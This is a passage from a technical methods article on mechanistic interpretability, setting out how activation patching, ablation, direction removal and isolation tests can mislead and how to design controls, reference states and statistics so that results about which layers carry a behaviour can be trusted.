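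At layer 39, copying only the attention output had 85% of the effect of copying the whole vector, measured by how strongly the donor's language appeared in the stream a few layers later. The MLP output at that layer worked against this effect. Attention in the window therefore carries information about the language to the position where the model uses it. The model could still have identified the language much earlier, at the positions of the passage, and Mazaheri doesn't claim to have traced the route from there.

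*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes further controls for this kind of claim. It compares patches from a prompt that requires a different computation with patches from two control prompts, one that requires the same computation in different words and one that has the same answer but requires a different computation. If the control patches change the output just as much, the patch may have carried wording or a familiar answer. Zeroing some heads and putting their own activations back on the same prompt can't rule this out, because the model recovers regardless of what the heads were carrying.

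### Adding a direction and removing it

Researchers often test a single direction in the residual stream by adding it to see whether a behaviour appears, then removing it to see whether the behaviour stops. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did both with Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts asked for writing that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise, and the model sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of writing it.

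Jalal-Kamali used 50 prompts to calculate the direction, subtracting the average activation at layer 40 for prompts that didn't lead to clarifying questions from the average for those that did. Jalal-Kamali then scaled the direction to length 1 and added different multiples of it at layer 40 while the model answered 50 other prompts.

| Multiple added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
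| Answers with a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The direction controls the behaviour, but the largest additions at layer 40 were about as long as a typical residual vector there (median length 12.1). Additions that large show how later layers respond to the signal, but not how much of it layer 40 normally supplies.

For the removal test, Jalal-Kamali set the component along this direction to zero at all 80 layers. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9. When the two halves of the prompts exchanged roles, they fell from 23 of 50 to 5. Removing a random direction had almost no effect on the number of questions, although it changed the wording of most answers. The model therefore relies heavily on the direction but can sometimes ask clarifying questions without it.

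Removing the direction at layer 40 alone might have done much less, because later layers can write it again. Suppose the activation has a value of 5 along the direction after layer 40, and the experimenter sets it to zero. If layers 41 to 50 then add 4, based on other information in the stream, a component that reads the direction at layer 51 still receives most of the signal. Grafting before the last write has the same problem. Removing the direction everywhere prevents it, but the result then applies to the direction throughout the model, not to any one layer.

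A push of −12 at layer 40 eliminated the behaviour, while removing the signal at every layer did not. This doesn't show that layer 40 matters more than the other layers combined, because the push is a stronger intervention that reverses the signal instead of only setting it to zero.

### Does removing one direction remove the information?

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that removing one direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information in that direction. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read something from a model's activations, and researchers often remove the direction that the probe uses. But the model may hold the same information in other directions.

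In Jiang's example, the activation is h = (y, y), where y is 0 or 1, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still in the activation.

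Real networks behaved similarly. Jiang trained small transformers and other sequence models on tasks such as reporting whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe matched the old one's accuracy in nearly every case. To remove more of the information, Jiang kept training probes and deleting their directions until no probe could beat chance or the number of deleted directions reached a limit.

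On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Deleting the larger set of directions removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random sets of the same size removed less than 4%. The information had looked unimportant only because deleting a single direction left most of it in place.

This method removes only what a linear probe can read, and in larger pretrained models it usually reached its limit before the probes fell to chance. One small model was also a counterexample, because it still solved the task when probes could no longer read the information from one layer.

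The removal test supports the claim that Llama uses that particular direction when it asks clarifying questions. Llama still asked some after the removal, but this doesn't show that it can ask them without the underlying information, which may remain in other directions.

### How far apart are patching and ablation?

Patching and ablation can disagree even when components simply add their contributions to a score. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows why. Let a(x) be what a component adds to the score on input x. Copying its value from input A into a run on input B changes the score by

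a(A) − a(B)

while zeroing the component on input B changes the score by

−a(B)

The first quantity depends on the contrast between two inputs and the second on the component's level on one input. Neither limits the other.

Suppose two components each add 1 to a model's score on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the model answers "yes" when the score is positive. The score is 2 on A and −1 on B. Copying either component's output from A into B raises the score on B to 0.5 and changes the answer to "yes". Zeroing either one on B raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Patching either component is therefore sufficient to change the answer on B, although neither component is necessary for the original answer.

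Part of this disagreement comes from the reference state. If the experimenter ablated by copying a value from A instead of using zero, the two interventions on B would be identical. We therefore need to check that both tests use the same reference state before treating a gap between patching and ablation as evidence of redundancy.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared patching with zeroing in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of prompts for the task of choosing the right name. For each pair, a search over 364 attention heads and MLPs found up to six components whose clean values best restored the clean answer in a corrupted run. Khemais then zeroed the same components on the clean prompt. The last column shows the gap, which is the difference between the recovery from patching and the effect of zeroing.

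| Names in the prompts | Recovery from patching | Difference between prompts left after zeroing | Gap between the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | 0.224 |

The gaps range from 0.224 to 0.852, but they are absolute values, so they don't show which intervention had the larger effect. The middle column is easier to interpret. For Anna and Mike, patching six components restored the whole difference between the prompts, yet zeroing them left 76% of it. Those six components are sufficient to carry that difference, but much of it can reach the output without them. For Sarah and Tom, zeroing left only 17% of the difference, so the two tests largely agree.

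Five pairs of prompts for one task can't show how large such gaps usually are. The five circuits also had only one attention head in common.

A small experiment posted on a web forum in 2026 shows contrast and level more clearly. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B and two prompts that each listed four fruits, repeated three of them and left the model to supply the fourth. The missing fruit was mango in the clean prompt and orange in the corrupted prompt. The score was the logit for "Mango" minus the logit for "Orange".

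| Layer 12 attention | Mango missing | Orange missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9.35 | −10.72 |
| Zeroed | about 8.7 | 0.08 |

Copying the layer's attention output from the first prompt into the second recovered 80% of the difference in the model's output between them. Zeroing the layer's attention output barely changed the result on the first prompt but left the model without a clear answer on the second. The experimenter concluded that the layer is normally redundant but becomes necessary when the input is corrupted.

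The second prompt isn't damaged, though, and "Orange" is its correct answer. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that the rest of the model favours "Mango" and the attention in layer 12 supplies most of the evidence for "Orange" when orange is missing. An ablation on the first prompt alone would not have shown this. We can't tell from a single pair of prompts whether the bias towards "Mango" comes from the order of the fruits, the words themselves or something else.

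Interactions between components can widen these gaps. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the measured effect of patching one component also includes terms that depend on the state of other components. These extra terms grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible if the model responds almost linearly between the two. In GPT-2's circuit for the name task, these terms hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. *Beyond Importance* (2026) adds that inserting the wrong content can disrupt a model much more than deleting a component's output, so disruption from a patch is also weak evidence that the model needs the component.

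### Necessary and sufficient tokens

The same two tests can also be applied to token positions within a layer. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Working on one layer at a time, they zeroed the vectors at the full stops and question mark to test whether these were necessary. To test whether these vectors were sufficient, they kept them and zeroed all the others.

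| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | none |

GPT-2 stayed accurate when only the punctuation positions were kept in layers 7 to 11, so by that depth those positions held what the model needed to answer. But the earlier layers had run normally on the whole text, so the test doesn't show that the later layers could have computed the answer from punctuation alone.

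The question mark may also matter in the late layers mainly because it comes at the end of the prompt, where a language model normally produces its prediction. If the researchers read the answers at that position, zeroing its vector near the end of the network would do severe damage whatever token was there. Putting another word after the question mark would help to separate the effect of position from that of punctuation.

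One result shows that a part that is sufficient on its own can fail when more of the model's state is present. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough for high accuracy. But accuracy was low when the researchers zeroed only the full stops, keeping the question mark and all the ordinary words. With the question mark kept and the full stops still zeroed, accuracy was high when they kept one in 15 of the other tokens and fell as they kept more.

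Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark's signal. Later attention layers may use those tokens when they are available, and the tokens may be misleading without the full stops. Whatever the cause, the full stops at layer 4 are necessary when the ordinary words are present, but not when the question mark is the only token left.

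## How should the two tests be run so that the result can be trusted?

Many misleading results come from causes like a missing run, a score that has reached its limit or a comparison with the wrong model. Experimenters can avoid most of these problems if they choose the reference state and the measures first, then test every combination of a few large groups of layers, and only then search for a smaller block.

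### Choosing the reference state

The reference state should be chosen first because it determines what the result means. For a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, the weights from before fine-tuning are usually best because the tests then measure only what fine-tuning added. Activations from another prompt are better for finding what distinguishes two prompts. Zeros or averages can be used when there is no suitable earlier model.

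Two runs check the setup. With every group on, the model should match the trained model, and with every group off, it should match the reference. If some parts stay on throughout, as the MLP updates did when Perlman and colleagues tested RankLLaMA, they have to stay on in the run with every group off too. Gupta and colleagues did a similar check on their attention swaps by giving a checkpoint its own attention patterns, and its logits stayed the same to four decimal places.

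Repeating the main tests with a second reference state also helps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) replaced activations with zero first and then with averages, since zero has no special meaning as an activation value. The choice of reference state can change the result a good deal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) isolated GPT-2's circuit for the name task and found that it scored lower when the other components received activations from random prompts instead of averages. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average.

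### Measuring the behaviour and general competence

An ablation that breaks the model removes every behaviour, so the experimenter also needs to measure abilities that should survive. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head in OLMo 2 7B with its average, the rate at which the model followed misleading cues fell from 58% to 48%, but its accuracy without a cue also fell, from 100% to 83%.

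The competence test should resemble the behaviour test in everything except the behaviour. For a model that has learned to give risky financial advice, the competence test could use factual questions about finance in the same format.

The behaviour is best recorded as both a rate and a continuous score. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that general damage can look like recovery. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits on the clean prompt and trails by 4 on the corrupted one. A patch that gives the two answers equal logits moves the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery even if the patch restored nothing. Reporting the two logits separately can reveal this.

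### Running every combination

With k groups there are 2^k combinations. For three groups, the eight combinations are the three ablations, the three isolations and the two endpoints. For four groups, the two tests and the endpoints cover only 10 of the 16 combinations and miss the six pairs. Six groups need 64 runs. None of these runs requires training, so running every combination is often practical for up to about six groups.

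Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, used a full design on much smaller parts. The model, Geneformer, is an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov tested eight triplets of features (patterns of activity that a separate network had extracted), with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. For each triplet, Kendiukhov switched off every feature, every pair and all three together in 200 cells, and measured the effects on features in layer 17. The ratio

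R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

compares the effect of removing all three with the sum of their separate effects. Each d is a change measured in standard deviations. The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway, and the matching ratio for pairs was 0.74.

The results fit better with features along a single path, where turning off the first does most of the damage, than with Kendiukhov's conclusion that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information. If the features were copies, like M and D in the invented example, the joint effect would be larger than the sum of the separate ones, but it was smaller. A backup should also matter most when the other features are off, yet turning off the third feature after the other two added very little, with a median effect between 0.006 and 0.184. Opposing effects could also lower the ratio, because the formula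 adds the sizes of effects and ignores their signs.

The full design also lets us check the claim that redundancy deepens from pairs to triplets. If each feature has an effect of 1, a ratio of 0.74 means each pair has an effect of 1.48, which is 0.52 less than the sum of 2. Three such shortfalls would reduce the triplet's effect from 3 to 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The observed ratio of 0.59 is higher, so the triplets show no overlap beyond what the pairs imply.

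### Minimal sufficient sets and minimal cut sets

The experimenter sets a threshold for the behaviour and counts a run as showing the behaviour if it reaches that threshold. A minimal sufficient set is a set of groups that produces the behaviour in isolation but stops doing so if any group is removed. A minimal cut set is a set of groups whose ablation removes the behaviour, where ablating only some of them would not.

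Suppose either the middle group M or the deep group D is enough by itself, and the early group E does nothing. The minimal sufficient sets are {M} and {D}. The only minimal cut set is {M, D}, because the behaviour survives if only one of them is ablated. If the behaviour instead requires both M and D, the only minimal sufficient set is {M, D}, and the minimal cut sets are {M} and {D}.

If adding layers never hurts, a set is a cut set exactly when it shares a group with every minimal sufficient set. This is because the behaviour survives an ablation only if at least one minimal sufficient set stays fully active, and ablating a group from each of them leaves none complete. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version of this rule for circuits and use it to search for the smallest ones.

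The minimal sufficient sets and minimal cut sets depend on the threshold. In the invented example used earlier, M alone reached 80% and D alone reached 70%, so a threshold of 60% makes {M} and {D} the minimal sufficient sets. At 72%, D is sufficient only together with E, so the minimal sufficient sets become {M} and {D, E}, and the minimal cut sets become {M, D} and {M, E}. The results should therefore include the scores alongside the sets.

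The rule fails when adding layers can make the output worse. Hadad and colleagues give a toy circuit of six components that each output 0 or 1, and the circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of them do. The first component alone always gives the right answer. Adding the second makes the answer wrong on some inputs, and adding the third, which always equals the second, cancels the error. Removing only the second component from the full circuit breaks it, so that component is a cut set even though the first is sufficient without it. A search that removes one component at a time can also get stuck at the first three, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, although removing the second and third together leaves a circuit that works.

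Something similar can happen in a real model. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that can run some of its layers twice. Removing the output of layer 8's MLP (a mixture of experts) raised the model's prediction error by 10.23 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing both of the layer's outputs raised it by only 9.07. The difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the one the rule predicts.

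With three groups, there are 12 ways to add one group to a set that lacks it, and the eight runs cover all of them. If any addition lowers the score by more than the measurement error, the experimenter should read both the sufficient sets and the cut sets directly from the runs instead of deriving one from the other.

### Finding a smaller block

A third of a model is a large block of layers, so the next step is to slide a smaller window along the model and run both tests at each position. A 32-layer model has 29 windows of four layers, 27 of six and 25 of eight, so the two tests take 162 runs in total. Using several widths helps because a narrow window may cover only part of a mechanism, while a wide one locates it only roughly.

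The experimenter can then shrink the best window by putting its layers into the reference state one at a time, keeping each change that leaves the behaviour above the threshold. If no window reaches the threshold, the experimenter can extend the best one with whichever neighbouring layer helps most. If adding layers never weakens the behaviour, a shrinking search that tries every layer ends with a minimal sufficient set. There may be others, possibly smaller, so the search is worth repeating from a different window or in a different order.

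A window's score measures the joint effect of all its layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, either in windows or one layer at a time. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum of the single-layer effects, so they recommend testing single layers first. Li and Janson's results in the same model show why single-layer tests are useful. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 together recovered 42.6% of the probability of the right fact, and separate tests showed that layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone.

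Windows also miss combinations of layers that are far apart. No six-layer window includes both layer 14 and layer 29, the two that stood out in RankLLaMA. After finding a good window, the experimenter can add distant layers to it one at a time.

### Replacement values outside the normal range

An average can be a value that a component never produces. If a component outputs 5 on half of the prompts and −5 on the rest, its average is 0, which the later layers may never have received from it in training. Any damage caused by this unfamiliar value then looks like damage from losing the component's information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Such a shift can be harmless, but it can also trigger computations that never occur on ordinary inputs.

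Zhang and Nanda traced such a case in GPT-2's name task. The name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When the researchers added random noise to the repeated name, these heads gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. When they instead replaced the repeated name with the other name in the sentence, the heads attended to one name as usual. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers recovered the full logit difference after the replacement, but only 49% of it after the noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove.

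Isolation is especially vulnerable to this problem because it replaces most of the model. Hadad and colleagues isolated circuits in four small image classifiers by replacing everything else with zeros or averages. Only 33 to 63% of these circuits kept working for every replacement value that slightly altered images could produce. A search that checked this property mathematically found circuits of similar size that always passed, but it took up to an hour and a half per circuit, compared with less than a second without the check. This is far too slow for large language models.

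A check that takes less compute is to measure how unusual each replaced activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between dimensions. By default it flags distances above 2. This cut-off is too strict for long vectors, because a typical activation with 4,096 roughly Gaussian dimensions lies about 64 units from the average (the square root of 4,096). A cut-off based on normal activations that were not used to fit the distribution would work better. The library also treats an unusual activation as harmful if it has a large effect, but a large effect can be genuine. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) more reliably tests such detectors on interventions already known to be harmful or harmless.

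### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to choose a better replacement. Their method, optimal ablation, gives component A the constant value

a* = argmin_a average of L(M_A(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M_A(x, a) is its prediction with A set to a, and L measures the difference between the two. The constant a* is the value of a that changes the model's predictions least on average. The researchers find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean.

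A replacement can do harm by deletion, which removes information about the input, or by spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input deletes all the information the component carried about it, so if one such replacement does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing. A random replacement of this kind can't do less harm on average than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants.

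Spoofing had a large effect. On the name task, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss with zeros, 17.7% of its loss with activations from random prompts, and 33.0% of its loss with averages. In isolation tests, the best 1,000-connection circuit with optimal constants replacing everything else had 62% less loss than the best one with averages.

Optimal ablation can give misleading results for learned behaviours, because the constant it inserts can itself produce the behaviour. In earlier experiments, a single fixed vector could make a model take risks or raise its maths scores. If fine-tuning made a model cheerful on every prompt, the best constant might restore the cheerfulness after the ablation, and the removed block would seem not to matter. Optimal ablation therefore suits behaviours that depend on the particular input. For a general tendency, restoring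 the weights from before fine-tuning is safer. The constants must also be fitted on different prompts from those used for scoring, and fitted separately for each combination of groups.

### Trained layers with unfamiliar inputs

Restoring old weights avoids artificial constants, but it combines layers that were never trained together. During fine-tuning, the deep layers learned from the outputs of the updated early and middle layers. In the isolation test, they receive the base model's vectors instead. If the behaviour disappears, the deep updates may lack the mechanism for it, or they may contain a mechanism that needs a signal from the updates to earlier layers.

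This mismatch affects the tests unequally:

| Test | Trained updates that receive unfamiliar input |
|---|---|
| Ablate early | Middle and deep |
| Ablate middle | Deep |
| Ablate deep | None |
| Isolate early | None |
| Isolate middle | Middle |
| Isolate deep | Deep |

Ablation can therefore overstate the importance of early layers, and isolation can understate what deep layers learned. Isolating the early group also has a problem, because its output goes to base layers that never learned to use it.

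Ablation is the cleaner test for the deep group. Comparing the full model with one that lacks only the deep updates shows what those updates add to the inputs they were trained on. If they add a lot in this comparison but nothing in isolation, the experimenter can say that they contribute when the earlier updates are present. If general competence also drops in isolation, that suggests the mismatch between the deep updates and their inputs has disrupted the model more broadly.

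### Block sizes and score limits

Larger groups of layers have an advantage because they are more likely to contain whatever matters. If an experimenter splits 32 layers into groups of 6, 20 and 6, the middle group will probably appear most important in both tests even if the behaviour is spread evenly. Groups of 11, 10 and 11 are fairer. Repeating the tests with the boundaries moved by two or three layers shows whether a boundary has cut through an important region.

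Percentages can make separate contributions look like overlap, and this effect is strongest at 100%. Suppose a model gives the trained answer whenever its margin over the alternative is positive. The margin is −2 with no updates, and each of three groups adds 3.

| Active groups | Margin | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0% |
| Any one | 1 | 100% |
| Any two | 4 | 100% |
| All three | 7 | 100% |

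Every group is sufficient and none is necessary when judged by the rate. But each group adds exactly 3 to the margin in both tests, so their contributions don't overlap. The behaviour survives each ablation only because the full model has more margin than the behaviour requires. A report should therefore include logits or margins as well as rates.

When Gupta and colleagues first compared two stages of training, the model gave in to two of their three strongest cues 98 to 100% of the time at both stages. This ceiling left almost no room for a difference to show, but one appeared when they used weaker cues.

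A score can also be so close to its minimum that it has little room to fall. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the model gave the right name a probability of only 3% on the corrupted prompt, so restoring a head that suppresses this name could lower the probability by at most 3 percentage points. They detected both known suppressing heads with the logit difference but only one with probability.

### Controls

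A block's score means little until we know how other blocks of the same size perform. These controls should also match the block's spacing, because neighbouring layers can interact differently from scattered ones. In *Accordion*, removing six or nine consecutive layers did only 16 to 27% of the damage predicted by adding up the single-layer effects. For two sets of six spaced layers, the figures were 84% and 93%. The sets contained different layers, so spacing may not be the whole reason, but a scattered random set is a doubtful control for a contiguous block, and randomly placed contiguous blocks are better.

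Gupta and colleagues disclosed a mistake in their controls. They meant to compare swapping six middle layers with swapping random layers elsewhere, but in a first run, a bug in the code that drew the random sets made six of the eight overlap either the middle layers or the layers with heads that attend to the cue. Controls that contain part of the suspected mechanism can reproduce its effect and make the tested block seem no more important than random layers. The researchers excluded all eight sets from the comparison but kept them in the released results. A few lines of code can print the layers in each control set and check them for overlap.

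Two random control sets are also too few. The researchers first planned two per comparison on held-back cue types, and one set moved 47% of the difference between the checkpoints, above their limit of 30%. They then ran eight sets for each model, and 45 of the 48 results stayed below the limit. However, they chose the new pass mark of 90% after seeing the first result.

Another control replaces the learned update with a random one in the same layers. For a LoRA adapter, the experimenter can replace BA with a random matrix of the same rank and size. If the random update changes the behaviour just as much, the effect comes from disturbing those layers rather than from what they learned. Gupta and colleagues used this control with simple shifts to the attention queries in Tulu. The shifts calculated from training reproduced about half of the difference between the checkpoints, while random shifts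 of the same length reproduced −5 to 0% of it.

The best of 81 windows will look better than it is, because its high score is partly luck. The experimenter should choose the window on one set of prompts and score it on another, splitting the prompts so that no underlying question appears in both sets. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, 45 of the 120 held-out items repeated a question from the other half with a different cue. Any claim about the training method also requires several fine-tuning seeds, since a single trained model shows only where the behaviour ended up in one run.

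The experimenter should report a confidence interval for the difference that supports the claim. For redundancy this is I − A, the isolation gain minus the ablation loss, which is calculated from the rates in four runs. With 100 prompts and rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of 5 points, and I − A has a standard error of 10 points if the four rates are independent. Using the same prompts in every run usually reduces this error. The experimenter can then resample the prompts many times, recalculate I − A each time, and report the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

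A sweep over layers also needs a correction for the number of tests, but a statistically significant effect doesn't make a layer important. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed features linked to single tokens from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. After correction, the removal had a significant effect in 31 of the 32 layers, but the average change was only −0.006 logits in layer 0, compared with −1.828 in layer 1. The remaining layer had only one such feature to test, so its result isn't evidence of no effect. To claim that a block doesn't matter, an experimenter needs an interval for its effect that lies entirely within a range fixed in advance as negligible.

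### What each result supports

These claims apply only to the reference state, measures and prompts that the experimenter used. G stands for the tested group.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Ablating G removes the behaviour, isolating G preserves it, and competence holds | G can produce the behaviour, and the other groups can't replace it |
| The behaviour survives both tests, in margins as well as rates | G can produce the behaviour, and so can the other groups |
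| Ablating G leaves the rate unchanged but lowers the margin | G contributes, but the model has margin to spare |
| The behaviour disappears in both tests, and competence holds | The model needs G, but G alone is not enough in this setup |
| Ablating G preserves the behaviour, and isolating G loses it | The other groups can manage without G, which may still matter in other combinations |
| The behaviour disappears only when both M and D are off | The model needs at least one of M and D |
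| Behaviour and competence fall together | The intervention damaged the model, so the location remains unknown |
| Random blocks of the same size and shape do as well as G | The number of active layers matters, but there is no evidence that G is special |
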